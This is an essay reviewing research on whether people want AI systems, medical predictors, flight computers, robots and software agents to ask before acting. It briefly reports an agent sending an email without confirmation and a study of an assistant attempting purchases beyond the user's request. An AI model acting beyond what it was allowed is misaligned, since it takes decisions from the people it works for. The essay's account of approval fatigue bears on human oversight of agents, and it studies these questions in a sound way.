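Relatives don't seem to realise how often they misjudge a patient's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. On 11 questions about the end of life, such as how much it mattered to choose the place of death, they picked their partner's exact answer from four options only 5.1 times on average. They did better at judging whether something was important to their partner at all, getting this right 8.6 times. On three questions about medical treatment, they averaged 1.9 correct answers. Yet more than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

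The first predictor built with machine learning did somewhat better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, one on data likely to be in health records, and one on more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6 percent of the time.

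In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3 percent of people wanted resuscitation. If the 1,811 participants answered similarly, a program that guessed "yes" for everybody would have been right about 63 percent of the time, so the best model added only about seven points. Some other questions are even easier to predict. Almost 95 percent of Meier and colleagues' respondents wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they had little hope of regaining their capacity to decide, so a program could be that accurate by giving the same answer for every patient.

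Language models have reached about the same level. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 choices between two cancer treatments, which differed in features such as expected survival and cost. GPT-4 then correctly predicted 70.5 percent of the patient's next 20 choices. Its accuracy was 53 percent with five sample answers and 64 percent with ten, after which more examples helped little. But the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people who had had cancer. In the later *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe the earlier data as homogeneous and say it remains unclear whether language models can predict choices that reflect differences between individuals.

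GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model may do better. Earp and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a study in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and values almost as accurately as they repeated their own answers two weeks later. But those questions were not about medical treatment.

Patients' changes of mind may also limit how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Nobody can check a prediction about a patient who never recovers. Researchers can test the software only on people who can still say what they would want, and these people may choose differently in a real illness than they say they would in an imagined one.

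No existing predictor comes close to "knowing best" the way the flight assistant does. If a tool is wrong three times in ten, a doctor has good practical reason to ask any patient who can answer.

### Would people want one?

In a survey at a hospital in Washington, DC, 1,135 patients read about a predictor based on people of similar age, gender, education and cultural background. Fifty-five percent called it a good idea and 45 percent a bad one. The patients then imagined that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions and said how doctors should use the prediction.

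| What doctors should do with the prediction | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family, who then decide | 54.1% |
| Follow it unless the family disagrees | 17.7% |
| Follow it even if the family disagrees | 7.1% |
| Not use it at all | 15.2% |

Most patients wanted the tool to advise, and very few wanted it to make the final decision. About one in six skipped the question, so support may have been lower than these figures suggest.

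Patients who opposed the predictor mostly doubted it would work. They said they were unlike other people, or that their family already knew what they wanted. A few objected in principle, but their worry was about stereotyping. This is weak evidence that people don't mind a prediction replacing their own answer, because they could not have given one in the scenario.

Patients may also care less about who decides than the table implies. Earp and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants. Many seem to want their family to decide because they expect their family to be right about what they want.

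Relatives see this differently. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 would support using a predictor if it improved accuracy, but 24 thought the relative should decide whether and how to use it. They reasoned that whoever is responsible for the decision should also have the authority to make it. Like the players in the bargaining game who preferred an AI advisor to an AI delegate, they wanted help without giving up the decision. Some wanted relatives to keep control because they feared hospitals might use a predictor to deny patients expensive care.

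Clinicians picked the small group of people who were interviewed, so the exact proportions mean little. But relatives have good reason to want help. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of people who made decisions for a relative in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did almost 82 percent of those who made end-of-life decisions.

No study appears to have tested whether people would accept a prediction instead of being consulted while they can still answer for themselves. The nearest evidence concerns AI in general. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of patient and family advisory councils strongly rejected letting AI make treatment decisions autonomously, rating the idea 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The group was very small and highly educated, and its members were not told that the AI would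 know what they wanted. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults, of whom 63 percent wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*. People who want that say might still let AI predict their choices.

### Why a forecast is not consent

Even if the predictors became far more accurate, some would object that a correct prediction is not consent. When a patient agrees to an operation, she gives the surgeon permission to cut her open, which would normally be an assault without it. He does not get that permission by predicting that she would agree, because he can do so without her doing anything. Similarly, a bank that correctly predicts that a customer would approve a transfer does not have the customer's instruction to make it.

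Annoni (2024) argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* that respecting a patient's autonomy involves more than delivering the right treatment, and doubts whether using a predictor can respect the autonomy of somebody who has lost the capacity to decide. Annoni still thinks these tools may be worth developing, because using them could honour a patient's identity and relieve her relatives of some of the burden.

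The best reply to the consent objection is probably that it applies to every available option when a patient is unconscious and left no instructions, since nobody can get her consent. Her doctors can follow a prediction, a relative's guess, or their own view of what is good for her. Choosing the treatment that fits her values at least treats her as an individual. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences takes this approach in *Decisions on cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, which normally requires explicit consent but lets doctors act on a patient's presumed wishes and interests in an emergency, because a person in cardiac arrest cannot consent.

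Other critics say that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues answer that this standard would rule out many relatives too. Suppose a husband accurately reports what his wife told him last month but has no idea why she felt that way. Few people would say that doctors disrespect her by listening to him. This is a good answer to the complaint about understanding, but it doesn't meet the objection about consent, because the software, unlike the husband, may report a preference she never expressed.

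Asking people's permission in advance would answer the objection more directly. Earp and colleagues want the use of a predictor to be voluntary whenever possible, so that people can decide beforehand whether doctors may use one, which data it may draw on, and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views. Their 2026 paper also discusses Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that the software draft a person's advance directive, the document that records her wishes about future treatment. She would then correct and approve the draft while she still can. But the critics' main point would still stand, because the directive's authority would come from her approval, and the prediction would only save her some writing.

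Most people will not have given permission for a predictor to be used. In the Washington survey, 71 percent of patients had not completed an advance directive. Earp and colleagues list several options for people who never agreed to a predictor, such as asking relatives for permission, using only public information, or not using a predictor. They take no position on which is right.

### A patient who can still answer

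The consent objection is easier to judge when the patient can be asked. Suppose the woman choosing between tablets and an operation for her narrowed artery is awake, waiting for a scan that requires a general anaesthetic. This time a machine predicts with certainty that she would choose the operation. Her surgeon could ask her, but he waits until she is unconscious and then operates. She wakes up having had the treatment she would have chosen.

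Appealing to the patient's values no longer does much to justify what the surgeon did. The treatment respected them, but that justification worked for the unconscious patient only because nobody could ask her what she wanted. If matching a person's values were enough, the surgeon would have done nothing wrong, but most people would surely think he had.

One reason they could have for thinking so is that nobody should trust a surgeon who claims to be certain. A rule that doctors must always ask protects patients from doctors who are mistaken or who like operating. This is a strong reason for the rule, but it is instrumental, and it would weaken if outsiders could verify the machine's certainty.

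Another is that she would have minded, because she wanted the operation but also wanted to be asked first. Earp and colleagues report that the philosopher Mainz has raised a similar point against preference predictors, which is that people can have preferences about how others find out what they want, as well as about the treatment itself. In the terms used here, her *d* is positive, and the machine predicted that she would want the operation but not that she would want to be asked.

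That can be fixed, at least in the example, because the personalized predictor would also estimate preferences about the process. Suppose the machine predicts, again with certainty, that she won't mind at all that nobody asked her. Her *d* is then zero, the result is the best one for her, and nobody else is affected. Anyone who still thinks the surgeon wronged her must believe that he had a duty to ask her, whether or not she cared about being asked.

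This intuition is not conclusive. Nobody has met a perfect predictor, and people may be unable to set aside what they know about surgeons and errors. Predicted agreement also often seems to be enough in small matters. Someone who finishes a close friend's milk, knowing the friend won't mind, has hardly wronged him. But friends usually have an understanding about such things, which is a kind of permission, and a patient has no such understanding with her surgeon about her heart.

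### Something people like or something they are owed

Being consulted can therefore matter to a person as a preference, as a right, or as both. An assistant can weigh the strength of her preference, *d*, against the burden of interrupting her. A right to be consulted doesn't depend on how much she enjoys it. She can give up that right, but predicting that she would do so doesn't mean she has, for the same reason that predicting she would consent doesn't mean she has consented.

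A right to be asked may also require less asking than a preference for being asked. If the traveller tells her assistant to book whatever it thinks she would choose, she has authorised the later bookings, and none of them wrongs her as long as she can change her mind. If she also likes choosing, she loses a little each time it books without asking. A person with a *d* of zero would lose nothing by never being asked, but she may still have a right to be asked once.

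The Parkinson's patients who would let their doctor decide, but only with their consent, seem to have thought along these lines. People can be wrong about what they are owed, but believing they are owed something is different from wanting to be involved, and a survey that covers only involvement will miss that belief.

The amount people will pay to make a choice probably also doesn't show whether they think they are entitled to be asked. Someone who thinks she is entitled to be asked may see no reason to pay for it, and someone who pays may just enjoy choosing. Some participants in Freundt and colleagues' experiment put no value on choosing, but a surgeon would still need their consent.

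## Pilots and users of assistive robots

On large airliners, computers now do most of the direct flying between takeoff and landing, while the pilots give instructions, watch, and step in when necessary. Under *management by consent*, the computer proposes an action and waits for the pilot to approve it. Under *management by exception*, it acts unless the pilot stops it.

The pilot can veto the machine's plan whether it works by consent or by exception, but only a machine working by exception goes ahead if the pilot doesn't respond. For example, a flight-booking assistant that works by consent waits for the traveller to approve the 9:40 flight before booking it. An assistant that works by exception tells her it will book the flight in an hour unless she objects.

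### What pilots wanted

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots around 2000 for *Automation management strategies*. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent to both management by exception and full automation, and gave control as their main reason. They had reason to be cautious, since 78.2 percent said automation had surprised them at some point.

Control has a practical use in a cockpit. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, Japan. The copilot had accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept trying to land, but the autopilot worked against them, and at that time they could not override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. A pilot who knows about such accidents may want control as protection,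 whether or not she values it for its own sake.

The pilots were more willing to accept management by exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload, or were dealing with a less critical task. Time pressure and a heavy workload make being asked more of a burden. A less critical task makes protection less valuable, so it is more informative about *d*. If pilots cared a lot about being asked for its own sake, they should still want the computer to ask about unimportant tasks. Their answers suggest that for many of them *d* is smaller than the trouble of replying. However, a pilot who mainly wants the final say loses little under management by exception, because she can still stop the computer.

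### What pilots missed

A veto protects a pilot only if she notices what is wrong with the computer's proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in a simulator while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different problem. The pilots often missed it and let the computer go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

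Some of the clearances made no sense, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one (Olson and Sarter, 1999, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*). Others were reasonable, but the computer carried them out in a way the pilot did not expect. Pilots were particularly bad at catching these errors, and worst when the computer did more than they expected.

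Olson gives an example of a computer doing more than the pilot asked. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer on some aircraft also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to follow those restrictions. Pilots tend to check that the changes they asked for have happened, so they often miss others. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page to detect an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

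Automation also made some problems harder to spot. Pilots whose system loaded clearances automatically were less likely to notice that a "descent" would take them upwards. When the aircraft started to climb, some tried to work out what was wrong with the autopilot. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the system behaved inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training but had not yet learned enough from flying to make up for it.

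Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reported that pilots who trusted air traffic control more were worse at detecting conflicts, as were pilots who trusted the automation less. The second result is odd, because distrust should make people check more carefully. Perhaps the pilots who understood the system least also trusted it least.

These results suggest that being asked has less practical value. Suppose an assistant gets one booking in a hundred wrong, and the traveller notices half of its mistakes when it asks for her approval. She then has to answer 200 messages, on average, to prevent one bad booking. If she thinks she would notice every mistake, she will overestimate the protection she gets, and her wish to be asked will make her *d* look higher than it is. The pilots' preference for management by consent could partly reflect the same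 overconfidence, though the survey did not test this.

Management by exception does not solve the problem, because the person in charge still has to notice when something is wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied proposals to let pilots choose more of their own flight paths, with air traffic controllers managing only the exceptions. A controller who steps in early may interfere with a flight that would have been fine, but one who waits until the danger is obvious may have little time to act.

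### Robot arms and the feeling of acting

Pilots can let a computer control the aircraft's movements and still feel that they are flying it. Someone who uses a robot arm because she cannot use her own may care more about controlling the movements herself. Automation can make her less dependent on other people, but it can also weaken her *sense of agency*, the feeling that her own actions make things happen.

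In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robot arm over three weeks. One group steered the gripper themselves. The other clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm picked it up automatically. The two groups took about the same time to complete the tasks. Users of the automatic arm needed much less effort but were not correspondingly more satisfied. Average satisfaction was higher with manual control, according to Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*.

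This is weak evidence that people prefer manual control. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier report on the experiment by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, explains that each person used only one kind of control, assigned at random, so nobody compared the two. The researchers measured satisfaction with a questionnaire about how the device affected users' competence, adaptability and self-esteem. The manual group became faster and needed fewer commands over the three weeks, so they may have enjoyed mastering a skill. With only ten people, the difference could also be due to chance.

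The automatic arm also let its users choose what to pick up, although it did the steering for them. So even a preference for steering would not show that people want a machine to ask before it acts.

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues studied people with mobility impairments who used a robot to eat (*Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, 2020). According to Collier and colleagues' summary, participants tended to prefer versions that took more effort but gave them more control. Participants with milder impairments also seemed to expect more of the robot. Someone who can manage part of a meal alone may be less patient with a clumsy robot than someone whose only alternative is another person's help.

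Control over a feeding robot also has practical uses. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, 2025) describes a later system that people used in places such as a cafeteria and an office, and that one man used at home for ten meals over five days. When unexpected problems arose, users could overcome them by varying how much the robot did by itself. Until feeding robots rarely fail, users who want control over them will want it partly to make sure they get fed.

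*Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) reports another experiment, in which 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how much help a robot arm gave them. All of them settled on a level of assistance. Collier and colleagues note that the participants did not choose the settings that gave the best performance, even though they had already tried them. This is better evidence of a preference than Kim and colleagues' comparison, because the participants knew what they were giving up.

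### How automation changes the sense of agency

Collier and colleagues measured the sense of agency directly. Their 24 participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an object while a computer also steered. A number called α set the computer's share of the steering:

movement = α × computer's command + (1 − α) × participant's command

When α was 0, the participant steered alone, and when it was 1, the computer chose the direction. Each participant tried five levels of α without knowing which was which. After each one, they used a five-point scale to rate four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

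The more the computer steered, the shorter the arm's path and the lower the participants' sense of agency. Across all trials, the correlation between agency and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route. The study's design partly guaranteed the improvement in performance, because the computer always aimed straight at the object and the researchers judged performance by path length.

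Even so, on some trials with a lot of automation, the path was close to the shortest possible and the agency score was still above 3, the neutral point. This can happen when the participant steers in nearly the same direction as the computer. If α is 0.5 and she pushes the joystick 10 degrees to the left of the computer's route, the arm moves 5 degrees to the left, which is close to what she intended. If she pushes 60 degrees to the left, the arm moves only 30 degrees to the left, and she can see that it is not following her. Participants reported less agency when the arm's movement differed more from their own command, which fits a psychological theory that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected.

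The arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick. She could therefore stop it at any time, even when the computer chose the direction, but her sense of agency still fell. Being able to stop a machine apparently does not make its actions feel like one's own, so an approval prompt may do little for someone who misses that feeling.

A lower sense of agency did not necessarily make people avoid automation. In the second part of the experiment, participants set α themselves with a dial. They kept it at or near 0.5 in 53.6 percent of trials, near 1 (full automation) in about 20 percent, and at 0 (no automation) in 4.7 percent. The dial started at 0.5, so many participants may have left it there. But when they moved it to one end, they chose full automation about four times as often as none, even though the researchers had told them that speed did not matter. The sense of agency is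 therefore a poor measure of what people want.

Most participants were young adults from the general population. Collier and colleagues accept that disabled people may experience agency differently. They also cite studies in which automation increased the sense of agency, so the effect probably depends on the kind of help.

### Giving instructions in advance

A person might not need to steer a robot, or even approve its actions, if she has already told it what to do. Yang, Patel and colleagues (*Preserving Sense of Agency*, 2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate how much agency they would have with each. The table shows these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model for users who did not express particular trust in outsiders.

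| Robot | Who controls what it does | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled by the user | The user, throughout | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | The user, in advance | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The manufacturer, in advance | 1.5 |
| Remote-controlled by a professional | The professional, throughout | 1.4 |

Users who taught the robot kept about half of the agency they would have lost with a fully autonomous one, even though the robot they taught acted by itself. This suggests that advance instructions could replace some consultation. If the traveller has told her assistant to book aisle seats and avoid early mornings, she has had a say in every later booking, even if it never asks her again.

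However, 2.5 is below the middle of the scale, so agency was only partly preserved. Participants also read that they could take control of the robot they had taught if they didn't like what it was doing, whereas the fully autonomous robot could start tasks without a command. Some of the difference in ratings may come from the chance to step in later, not from the teaching. Nobody in the study had actually taught or used one of the robots.

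Instructions can also go wrong in ways that a later question would catch. Olson describes a 1992 crash near Strasbourg in which the crew tried to program a descent at an angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode from the one they assumed, so it treated the instruction as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

Yang and colleagues also asked which robot people would prefer for different tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, people preferred the autonomous robot and the one they had taught. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves, and the fully autonomous robot came last. Like the pilots, they wanted more say when a mistake would be more serious, as one would expect if they wanted protection.

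Risk is a weaker explanation for their answers about playing a board game with an ill mother. Participants most often wanted to control the robot themselves, and some preferred a professional to an autonomous robot because their mother might feel less lonely if a person was playing. One participant cared about which robot "best represents me". Who does it is part of the result, as with Scanlon's anniversary present.

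### Letting a robot assign the work

People who worked with a robot in a mock factory preferred to let it assign the tasks. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which each of 24 participants worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and build parts of a Lego model. Each participant did this three times, with authority divided differently each time. The robot always decided the order of the tasks.

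| Who assigned the tasks | Average time to plan | Average time to build |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to do so themselves. The researchers had expected people to like partial control best. One participant called comparing times and planning for three workers "a headache", but another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

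The result shows that *d* was too small to outweigh the effort of planning and the slower work that followed, not that *d* was zero. The researchers had told participants to plan quickly and finish as soon as possible, so anyone who followed the instructions had a reason to let the robot plan. The participants were students and young professionals who worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session, and it did not threaten their jobs. A factory worker who would have to follow its schedule for years might feel differently.

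The experiment also did not include a veto as a form of consultation. Participants either assigned tasks or accepted the robot's plan, but some suggested that the robot should assign the work and let people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed. That would have spared them most of the planning.

Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 participants and a human in place of the robot. Participants believed this person drew up the schedules, although the same algorithm produced them. They felt more liked and respected by the human than earlier participants had felt by the robot. But giving the human more authority improved participants' opinion of their partner less than giving the robot more authority had. People may mind a robot's authority less than a person's, which would fit a dislike of interference. A simpler explanation is that participants were impressed to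 see a robot plan the work but already expected a person to be able to do it.

### What separates the cases

Workload explains much of the difference between the pilots and the Lego builders. Planning for three workers under time pressure is tedious, and pilots became more willing to let the computer act when they were busy. But workload cannot explain why people with spinal cord injuries were no less satisfied with an arm that took more effort to use. Effort may put people off less when it lets them practise a skill. Participants who controlled the arm manually in Kim and colleagues' study improved over three weeks, whereas the Lego builders planned the whole team's work only once. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants likewise ranked the remote-controlled robot lower because they doubted they could control it well.

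Pilots and household robot users also want more control when a mistake could hurt somebody, mainly because protection matters more then. That wish should fade as machines become more reliable, provided people learn how reliable the machines are.

People may also want control over a robot arm because it does what most people do with their own hands. Those who have lost the use of their hands may have few chances to act without help, and they might value those chances even if the robot never made a mistake. This is plausible, but these studies cannot confirm it, because none of them gave disabled and non-disabled people the same physical and planning tasks and compared how much control they wanted over each. Such a comparison would also need to keep the effort and the quality of the results equal.

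If people want to control a robot arm because they wish to keep acting for themselves, we can infer little from this about whether travellers want a flight assistant to consult them, because approving a 9:40 flight doesn't feel much like lifting a cup to your mouth.

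## Software agents that ask before acting

A software agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, and its user sees few of them unless it stops to tell her. Answering a question about every action would take up most of her time, but if the agent never asked, she would discover its mistakes only after it had made them. Designers therefore need a rule for when the agent should ask, and a well-known one dates from the 1990s.

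### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In the late 1990s, interface researchers disagreed about whether to build better tools for people to use directly or agents that would do things for them. Horvitz (1999) argued for combining the two in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings. When a user read an email, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want a meeting in her calendar. It could then set up the meeting, ask whether she wanted it to, or do nothing. Horvitz's patent application from the same year also treats acting automatically and suggesting an action for the user to approve as separate options.

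The choice depends on *p*, the probability that the user wants the action. Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, give the formula:

value of acting = *p* × (value of acting if she wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if she does not)

The program works out the same sum for its other options and picks the highest.

Suppose the user wants the meeting with probability *p*, and setting it up is worth 1 if she wants it and 0 if she does not. On average, setting it up is worth *p*. Doing nothing is worth 0 if she wants the meeting and 1 if she does not, so on average it is worth 1 − *p*. Asking is worth 0.8 if she wants the meeting, because she gets it after a short delay, and 0.7 if she does not, because the question interrupts her. On average, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.1*p*.

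| Probability that she wants the meeting | Acting | Doing nothing | Asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 | Act |

The program asks when *p* is between about 0.27 and about 0.78. Asking beats doing nothing above the lower value, where 0.7 + 0.1*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, and it beats acting below the upper value, where 0.7 + 0.1*p* is greater than *p*.

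The limits depend on how harmful an unwanted action would be. If it did real damage and was worth −1 instead of 0, acting would be worth 2*p* − 1, and the program would keep asking until *p* reached about 0.89. The limits also depend on how disruptive the question is, which varies with timing. According to Microsoft's page on *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, LookOut could identify the best time to intervene.

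In this example, the program's only reason to ask is to get information. Once it is certain that the user wants the meeting, acting is worth 1 and asking 0.8, so it should never ask. That conclusion isn't inevitable, because a designer could add *d* to the value of asking. Leaving *d* out assumes that it is zero.

### What people say they want

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI before how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks from nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. They chose the entire task in 15 percent of cases, none of it in 16 percent, and something in between in the rest. On a scale from 0 to 4, people wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

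Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they stay involved, oversee it or keep the final say. The survey's evidence on whether people want to be asked comes from their own descriptions of how the AI should work. One participant wanted it to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

Their counts give less support to the part about final authority. Of 2,156 usable descriptions, 66 percent asked for help or collaboration and 48 percent asked the AI to carry out the task itself, with some asking for both. Only 8.8 percent explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide. Some of the others may have taken that right for granted, since the question didn't mention it, but these answers can't show that most people want a veto.

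In the survey, people who trusted the agent one point more, on a five-point scale, wanted about half a point more automation. People who worried one point more that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation, but by under a tenth of a point. If that worry reflects how much people value doing things themselves, that value matters much less than trust. However, trusting an agent with a task is nearly the same attitude as wanting it to do the task, so we would expect a strong link between them.

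Shao and colleagues (2025), whose study Wheeler and colleagues review, surveyed workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks. The workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. A positive *d* would produce a gap like this, but so would workers' fear for their jobs or their knowledge of difficulties that the experts had missed.

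People also want to be asked about choices that software can largely predict. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), about 200 people imagined training a personal assistant and decided which of their data it could share with other programs. They chose "always share" in 34 percent of cases and "never share" in 11 percent. In the other 55 percent, they answered for that occasion only and wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Yet a model that learned from their earlier answers, and from those of similar people, predicted their decisions with 85 percent accuracy.

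An assistant that is wrong 15 percent of the time can still learn a lot by asking, and the researchers had warned participants that it might collect data it did not need. Participants may therefore have wanted to be asked again only to prevent mistakes and unnecessary data collection. If people still wanted to be asked after seeing the assistant predict their answers correctly for months, that would be better evidence that they value being consulted for its own sake.

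### An email sent without a preview

The closest case to a machine that already knows what is best is an experiment in which an agent did an acceptable job without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, such as finding a payment deadline, comparing internships and emailing a professor. After each task, the students rated how much they would want the agent to ask before acting.

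Students most wanted to be asked about the email, which the agent wrote and sent without showing it to them first. Their wish to be asked averaged 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 mentioned the missing confirmation when asked what had been most confusing or risky. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning regret that the agent acted without permission, not that it acted badly.

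The students cared much less about being asked when the agent checked which file to submit for a grade, even though the researchers had designed that task to have the highest stakes. The agent only reported its answer, so the student could check it before submitting anything. But an email reaches somebody else and can't be taken back. In Horvitz's terms, an unwanted email has negative value, so the agent should ask even when it is fairly confident.

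The students' reasons for delegation regret were partly practical, so the regret may not show a positive *d*. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused in case the student wanted to add or remove something. This student wanted a last chance to supply information. The email was also the least successful of the five tasks, with an average rating of 3.70 out of 5 when the others scored at least 4.30, so some students may have wanted a preview because they would have improved it. A cleaner test would show students an email that they agreed they would have sent word for word, and then ask whether they minded that the agent hadn't checked with them first.

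### What people do

People can say in a survey that they want to be consulted without having to answer an agent's questions all day. The best records of what people do when they have to answer those questions come from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked by default for the user's approval before each action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of an AI agent. New users, who had used it fewer than 50 times, let it work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved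 from approving actions beforehand towards letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

More experienced users were readier to give up approval requests, which suggests that people did not value each request for its own sake and found many not worth the trouble of answering. But the figures do not track the same people over time, and users who disliked the agent may have left before their 750th session. More than half of the experienced users' sessions still involved some manual approval, although some users may never have changed the default.

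Users interrupted mostly for practical reasons. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 7 percent came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, for instance by testing the program, and even they may have wanted to check the agent's work.

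Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the approval requests they received, and that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command. The high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent of the agent's proposals if that share were sensible.

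An experiment in the same article separates the two possibilities. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise, and partway through each session one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Attention was therefore poor from the start and got worse as the number of requests increased. Being asked gave these testers little protection, as it had the pilots who approved faulty flight plans.

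The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than people with their own files at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. Since August, the default for most individual and team subscribers has been an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. This check blocked 89 percent of the commands that the testers saw. If an automated check protects people better than their own attention does, protecting them becomes a weaker reason to ask them. The change also makes future behaviour harder to interpret, because users who keep the new default may have no view about it.

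### Approval without agreement

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines why people who work in software approve agents' requests. It draws on interviews with 18 people and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Almost half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought the requests defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had a deadline in three hours, did not intend to read anything.

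Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Some tools learn from a user's past decisions to make later ones for her. If she clicked "allow" 50 times because she was tired or in a hurry, such a tool would treat those clicks as evidence that she approves of that kind of action, though she may never have considered it.

In the survey, 22.4 percent still refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. The survey doesn't show whether they wanted to catch mistakes or simply to be asked, and the volunteers who answered it may have had unusually strong opinions about permissions. Respondents may also have overstated how careful they were. Seventy percent said they paid close attention to permissions, which seems inconsistent with how the testers behaved, though the two groups did different work.

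*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better if they decide in advance what an agent may do. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

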